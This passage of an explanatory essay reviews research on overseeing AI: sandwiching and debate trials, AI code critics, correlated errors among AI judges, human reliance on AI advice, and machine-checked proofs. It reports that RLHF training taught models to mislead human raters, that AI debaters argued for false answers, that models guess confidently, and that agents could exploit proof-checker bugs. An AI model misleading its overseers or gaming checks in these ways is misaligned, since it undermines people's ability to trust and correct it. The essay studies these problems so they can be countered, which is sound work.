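The usual design is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is better at the chosen task than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without help from the experts, who then grade the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on both medical research and misinformation. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software, where the non-expert is a user who can't fully specify a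 program or check that it works.

Anthropic ran the first trial in 2022, using answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of school and professional exams. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test, and had five minutes for each story of about 5,000 words. Each group answered 100 questions while chatting with a model, then another 100 without it.

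| | Exam questions (%) | Timed reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone. But unlike real overseers, the participants saw the correct answer after each question. The results also leave out one person from each group who scored above 80% without help, because the design requires people who need the model. The other participants were sometimes too confident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

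Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the exam data in *Confirmation bias*. Participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

That strategy could produce the scores in the table. Suppose a person knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the other 57%. The expected score is 43 + 0.25 × 57, or about 57%. If the person accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, the score rises to 43 + 0.57 × 57, or about 75%. Both figures match the trial, even though this person never catches the model's mistakes. The match doesn't prove that participants behaved this way, since harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But if they did, the benefit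 would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

The reading results probably need another explanation. Participants there asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, which let them check some of its claims.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

The theory behind debate assumes ideal players, but two later trials tested debate with human judges. Both used hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, and this time the judges could not read the story at all. Each question had two possible answers, and one debater argued for each. The debaters could read the full story, and software showed the judge which of their quotations were genuine.

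For comparison, other judges dealt with a single adviser, a setup called *consultancy*. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people take turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. The judge decided when to end each debate, with a small penalty for each extra round. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as debater and adviser.

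*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the program kept the one it rated most persuasive. The team recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after a training and test phase, selecting them for their explanations and their agreement with one another, without using the correct answers.

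| Trial | Who argued | Debate (%) | Single adviser (%) | No help (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84 | 74 | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78 | 80 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 88 | 78 | 60 |

The advantage of debate seems to depend on how well the participants argue. Human advisers with the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right in 87% of the sessions where it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of those where it defended the right one. Adding an opponent helps little when judges can already spot the false arguments. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made it less accurate.

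The first trial is somewhat weaker evidence than the second. Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser sessions partway through, so the comparison was not fully randomized, and the ten-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Judges also had a useful sense of when they were right. In one version of the second trial, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

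These trials simulated a gap in information. The debaters had read something the judges had not, but the judges could understand any passage a debater showed them. An AI that reasons better than its overseer creates a different gap, because the overseer may see all the evidence and still not follow the argument. The trials also relied on trusted quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Finally, the trials did not test the theory's assumption that one debater argues for the right answer.

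### Debates about other subjects

The later *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19, on which judges may already hold strong views, instead of hidden texts. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used debates about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with no secret text to draw on. The human judges were non-experts recruited online, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the debate.

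The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The direction matches the reading trials, but the effect is much less useful. Guessing would score 50%, so more than half of the gain from debate only brought the judges up to that level. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give the final score a margin of error of about ten points. After a debate, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 94% in the reading trial.

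The claims were also simpler than most hard-to-check work. Each required specialist knowledge but no long chain of reasoning, so the trial provides little evidence about whether debate would help people judge a proof or a large program. The team also wrote the claims without having experts verify them. For AI judges, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, found no benefit on code and logic tasks when the AI critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

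### Critiques of AI-written code

Another kind of help is a written critique, which points to a possible mistake and leaves the person to decide. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write critiques of code from ChatGPT. To create test cases with known answers, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. Other programmers, with a median of five years' Python experience, then spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example.

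CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the programmers did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported many more nonexistent bugs and made many more trivial complaints. A critic that makes more claims finds more real problems but also raises more false alarms, so counting the bugs it finds is not enough to judge it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a later study of AI code review, therefore reports both false alarms and the share of errors found.

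Some programmers edited reviews drafted by CriticGPT. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms. Compared with reviews by programmers working alone, they were more thorough but contained more false alarms. In this experiment, people helped mainly by removing bad criticism rather than by finding what CriticGPT had missed.

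McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters saw no critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of how much critiques help people notice errors, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had singled out, and some reviewers may have believed a critique that was wrong.

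The test programs were short, but some bugs in real codebases involve many files. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier evidence that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to critique, so critics may not keep up with the systems they check.

Training on human approval can make this problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. They asked people to judge answers to reading and programming questions under a time limit. After the training, people approved more of the model's answers, but its accuracy did not improve. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming.

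### When the checker already knows the AI's answer

Real AI systems are usually more reliable than the single advisers in the debate trials, and people often see the AI's answer before checking it. This can lead to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what a person already believes.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which the AI was right on 75% of the questions. They told participants that it was right most of the time but not always. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants were likely to know these subjects well.

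In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, as in a one-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's original answer every time. Those who read the arguments reached 73% and the others reached 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

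The results were more encouraging than the average on questions the AI had originally answered wrongly. On these, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate than those who didn't. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs to be repeated. They also read the 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer despite the AI's original mistake. In 40 of these, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced together useful information. In another 20, the AI had argued for the right answer this time.

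The second study gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. This group got 73% right, and the group without the list got 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to help, so the result is weaker evidence that good research guidance doesn't help.

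After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the problem. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's explanation, even if the part that mattered was false. Online sources may also have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong, which would raise confidence without any bias.

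A small comparison group of ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered anyone's score, but a reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer at least avoids starting from it.

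These results set a higher standard for oversight methods. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which such a method helped human judges do better than they would by just hearing a modern AI's preferred answer and its reasons.

### When AI judges share mistakes

Organizations can also use AI systems as judges, which is cheaper than hiring people and makes it easy to add more judges. As with human judges, shared blind spots limit how much each extra judge helps.

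Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the errors. If they have the same blind spots, the second catches nothing new and both still miss 10%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

1% + ρ × 9%

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both checkers, more than five times as many as the independent calculation predicts.

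Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two very accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each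 model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as fairly similar.

The team then had nine AI judges grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since good models tend to resemble good judges, but a weaker correlation remained after the team adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges likely favor similar models because they approve wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake.

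Better models may not solve this problem. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues note that they found correlations but did not establish their cause.

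More recent tests suggest that shared mistakes remain common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but 15 random guessers would do about as well on four-option questions.

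A more varied panel may help. In the 2026 debate trial, Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each case after reading the debate. Panels that mixed models from several companies improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The researchers also gave judges on the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to imitate, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the different models and how much from the different instructions.

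## Studies of when people trust AI advice

In everyday use, a person gets an answer from an AI and decides whether to act on it. Accepting wrong advice is *overreliance*, and rejecting right advice is *underreliance*. *Appropriate reliance* means avoiding both errors, case by case.

Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right. One user accepts everything. Another judges each piece, accepting 90% of the right advice and rejecting 60% of the wrong advice.

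| | Accepts everything | Judges each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (appropriate) | 90 | 81 |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected (appropriate) | 0 | 6 |
| Total appropriate decisions | 90 | 87 |

The user who never catches a mistake gets the higher total, so blind trust would look better in a study that reported only this figure. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the same habits would give that user a total of 60 and the other user 78. The two would tie at an AI accuracy of about 86%.

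A better measure subtracts the share of wrong advice a user accepts from the share of right advice they accept. The first user scores 0 and the second scores 50 points, however accurate the AI is. The stakes matter too. If acting on right advice gains 1, acting on wrong advice loses 2 and rejecting advice changes nothing, the first user gains 70 and the second 73.

All these scores require ground truth, which a user with a hard case doesn't have. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes *outcome-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is judged by whether following it was sensible. If a person is right on 10% of hard cases and an AI is right on 90%, following the AI is sensible even when one of its answers turns out to be wrong. At the time of a hard case, the user can judge only the strategy,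 and needs an estimate of the AI's accuracy on similar cases to do so.

### People and AI together

In most experiments on AI advice, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

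| Performance of people and AI together | Average difference (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

In more than 95% of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to follow the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. On bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

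If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird watchers came close to this ceiling. The review readers, who were barely better than chance, had little basis for choosing between their own answer and the AI's.

This is discouraging for cases beyond the checker's skill, where the AI is usually the stronger of the two. However, the loss is relative to the AI alone. Where the AI was better, people with its help still did much better than people without it (+0.74). Results also varied widely around the average. Combinations did worse on tasks with a fixed set of options (−0.27) than on open-ended ones such as writing (+0.19), although the second figure could be due to chance. The analysis leaves out tasks that people and AI can do only together.

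The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find, read and pool new studies as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI as of October 26, 2026. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to older AI.

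The newer analysis is less informative about the latest models than its date suggests, because it covers only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes time, so most of the experiments probably used models that have since been replaced. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. For larger audits, it used an AI from a different model family, which could miss mistakes that it and the agents both make.

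Both analyses suggest giving people and AI different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had tried a fixed division, too few to judge. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of people or AI did better alone. These comparisons were exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

### Explanations that let the user check

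Developers often have an AI explain its answers, hoping users will notice bad reasoning. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only if it helps them verify the answer. Whether it accurately describes how the AI reached that answer is largely irrelevant for this purpose.

If an AI says only that a maze has a way through, the user must solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, the user can just check whether it crosses a wall. The route serves as a certificate, like factors that show a number isn't prime. This works less well for some answers. A route that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way through, and an AI that says there is no way through has no route to draw.

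Most explanations in the experiments instead showed which words or factors had most influenced the AI. For example, highlighted phrases in a hotel review show what influenced the AI, but a reader can't tell from them whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its recommendation. In 21 of the 24 where it did not, people working with the AI failed to beat the better of the two working alone. In the other three they succeeded, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. In all five results where the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. One of the five was Anthropic's trial with timed reading, in which participants could search the story for passages the model had quoted.

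The split is unusually clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, already knowing the results. The tasks also differed in whether a person could check the answer. People can confirm the answer to a trivia question or a maze, but nobody can confirm at the time whether a defendant will commit another crime. The split may therefore be due as much to the tasks as to the explanations.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The 2026 result is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, because an explanation that merely persuades people to accept all of the AI's advice will raise their scores if the AI is better than they are. Showing that explanations helped people judge the advice would require a comparison with the AI alone.

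Almost by definition, explanations do little to help people verify answers in hard-to-check cases. If an explanation let a competent person confirm the answer with reasonable effort, the case would be easy to check. Otherwise, the explanation may make the answer more persuasive without making it easier to judge. Users can do better by asking for evidence they can test, such as an input that crashes a program or a quotation from a trusted document. This won't work for every case, but it can make some of them easy to check.

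### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss errors they can recognize. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, partly because they gave up sooner. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. If an AI is right 99% of the time, its errors are as rare as those tools, and a reviewer could miss a similar share of them, though the exact figures may not carry over from scanning pictures to reading arguments.

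Attention also takes effort, which an employer has to pay for. The employer can see whether the final answer was right, but not whether a reviewer checked the AI's answer. Bastani and Cachon (2025) modeled this problem, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalized their result.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* the chance that checking catches and corrects the error, and *c* the cost of the effort to the reviewer. The employer pays *R* for each correct final answer. A reviewer who approves everything expects to earn (1 − p)R. One who checks expects (1 − p + pq)R − c. Checking is worth the reviewer's effort only if

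R > c/(pq)

Suppose checking takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches 80% of errors, and each undetected error costs the employer $5,000. The employer pays for checking only if the damage it prevents exceeds the payment.

| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct answer | Damage prevented per case | Does the employer pay for checking? | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $400 | Yes | 2% |
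| 2% | $62.50 | $80 | Yes | 0.4% |
| 1.5% | $83.33 | $60 | No | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $4 | No | 0.1% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, the final error rate almost quadruples, because nobody checks any more. A dollar of effort would still prevent $60 of damage on average, but the employer can't buy that effort for a dollar. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, this leaves managers to choose between putting off the better AI, accepting its occasional failures, and preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

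Yin, Su and Li prove that under any pay scheme based only on accuracy, however elaborate, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI improves. Their lower bound for all such schemes grows much more slowly than the pay in the table, in line with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer. The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that the employer can't fine them. A doctor who feels responsible for patients, or who could be sued, may stay attentive for less pay.

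They propose planting errors. Suppose the employer secretly replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one in 5% of cases and pays a bonus only when the reviewer corrects one of these. Checking is worthwhile for the reviewer if 0.05 × 0.8 × bonus exceeds $1, so any bonus above $25 is enough, however accurate the AI is. A diligent reviewer would earn the bonus in 4% of cases, so a bonus just above $25 would cost the employer an average of just over $1 per case.

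Both kinds of payment are difficult to use when cases are hard to check. An employer can't reward correct answers that nobody can identify. Planted errors require cases with known answers, and they must resemble the AI's real mistakes or reviewers will learn to recognize them. Paying people also doesn't give them skills they lack. In the trial by Recchia and colleagues, people grew more confident in the AI's wrong answers despite a bonus for correct ones.

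Knowledge at Wharton also advises choosing AI whose weak spots are predictable. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of cases, which calls for a payment of $125 in the example. If all its mistakes fell within a tenth of the cases, and users could tell which tenth, the error rate there would be 10%. The payment would drop to $12.50, and reviewers could ignore the other cases.

### The AI's own confidence

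An AI's stated confidence could help users find the answers that need attention, but an AI can be well calibrated on average and still be far too confident on hard cases. In the running example, the AI is right on 93.3% of all cases but on only an assumed 60% of the hard ones. If it stated 93% confidence in every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident by 33 points on the hard cases. A user who required at least 67% confidence would act on all the hard cases and lose 20.

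Most models vary their confidence, but the same thing can happen at any one confidence level. Suppose an AI gives 500 answers at 90% confidence. It is right on 423 of the 450 easy ones (94%) and 27 of the 50 hard ones (54%). Its overall accuracy is 450 out of 500, or 90%, so an ordinary calibration test would show no problem. If evaluators could grade only the easy answers, the AI would look slightly underconfident. The same could happen with confidence scores on unsolved patient cases and new proteins.

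An AI's review of its own work can fail in the same way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. This may not hold for newer models, but a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to notice that its answer is wrong.

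Even useful confidence scores may not change what people do. In the 2024 analysis, showing users the AI's confidence did not significantly change how well they and the AI performed together.

Without a trustworthy score, people form their own view of where an AI is reliable. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that they base this view too much on what people find easy or hard. Someone who sees a model miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything difficult, although it may outperform people on tasks they find hard. Similarly, someone who sees an AI solve one problem that is hard for people could rely on it too much by assuming it can solve others.

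### How often leading models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can say so or guess. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with 3,000 open-answer questions in fields that include law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions. If one gets 80 right and the other gets 50 right, their rates are 10/20, or 50%, and 10/50, or 20%.

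In fall 2026, the rates of leading models differed widely. At high effort, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort.

Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table uses these figures to estimate how Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 would each do on 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the ranking, and Anthropic has since replaced it.

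| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partly right | 36 | 10 |
| Net gain if right = +1 and wrong = −2 | 49 | 24 |

Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it was also wrong far more often. Users who can spot wrong answers would prefer it, but other users would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

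Developers can reduce guessing without giving up knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a later version of the test without the easiest questions, so it doesn't show that guessing has increased again.)

A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

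The test also covers only questions with known answers. A model could learn to decline obscure factual questions and still answer confidently when a long chain of reasoning has gone wrong. Whether a model declines can depend on how the user asks. Moon found that one added line made small models decline most questions.

### Referring the case to a person

When an AI declines a case, many systems refer it to a person. This works well if the person is better at such cases, but in the running example people are right on only 10 of the 100 hard ones. The table shows the results if the AI refers all 100, with the usual gain of 1 and loss of 2. The last row assumes an independent check that is never wrong and subtracts 0.2 per case.

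| What happens to the 100 hard cases | Right | Wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the AI's answer | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Act on the person's answer | 10 | 90 | −170 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check the AI's answer and act if confirmed | 60 | 0 | +40 |

A person who must answer every referred case does far more harm than the AI. Referral helps if that person is allowed to leave a case undecided, or has more time, more information or access to a test. In this example, a perfect check is worth buying at any price below 0.6 per case.

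Referral can also make better use of reviewers' attention. The AI makes 67 errors in the 1,000 cases, and 40 of them are in the 100 hard cases. If reviewers see only those 100, the AI will be wrong in two out of every five cases they review, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect and lower the pay needed to keep them vigilant. The other 27 errors would go through unreviewed. The AI must also identify which cases are hard, and it will not refer a case on which it is wrong but confident.

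## Machine-checked proofs in mathematics

The last example assumed an independent check that is never wrong, and mathematics has something close to one. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and nobody has to read the proof first.

### How a proof assistant works

Among mathematicians, the most popular proof assistant is Lean, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Work in Lean consists of definitions, which fix what terms such as "prime" mean, statements, which make claims using those terms, and proofs. This tiny theorem is adapted from Abramov's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025):

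`theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by rfl`

The statement, 2 = 2, comes before the `:=`, and the proof, `rfl`, comes after it. `rfl` stands for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. An author who has not finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place and carry on, so anyone judging the result must check that no `sorry` remains.

Lean treats a proof as an object that has to fit its statement. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every piece of the finished proof fits. As in an interactive proof, the check does not depend on the prover being trustworthy, so any mistakes the AI made on the way to the finished proof don't matter.

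Every proof starts from axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three standard ones. A Lean command lists the axioms that any theorem depends on, so a reader could see if an author had added the desired conclusion as a fourth.

The kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also built a formally verified checker, con-leche. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof unless someone asked it to, though some people worried that agents would.

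### Proofs too long for referees

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to work through far more cases than a person could check. As Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, such proofs were controversial at first. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof.

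The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. After several years, the journal's referees said they were 99% certain it was right but could not finish checking it. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took about 20 work-years and ran to half a million lines.

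AI has since removed most of that labor. According to Hales, Anthropic's system took 11 days in 2026 to produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is 13 million lines long.

### What AI proved in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a shorter version that they had verified themselves in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later formal proof of 14,831 lines, which takes two older published results as given.

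For the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the machine check was finished before human review. In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that solutions can "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. When Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) wrote *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* later that month, mathematicians had not yet finished reviewing the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper.

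The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic's Claude proved that more than 66% of them do, up from about 42%. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that there was no paper to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

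Eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof:

1. **Does the formal statement match the intended one?** The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
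2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules and no errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it.

The communities certified the proof one day after its release. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof succeed.

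### Valid, faithful and significant

"The proof has been verified" can mean several things. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate three layers:

- **Valid derivation:** does each step follow from the axioms and earlier steps? A kernel checks this at almost no cost.
- **Faithful statement:** does the formal statement, with all its definitions, mean what mathematicians meant? Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language has to judge.
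- **Significance:** is the result new, and does it matter? The research community decides this over time.

They measured the second task for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. A reader who trusts the kernel can therefore skip the proofs, which are more than 99% of the material. But the statements also introduced 218 new definitions instead of relying on Mathlib's, and a reader has to compare each one with its standard meaning.

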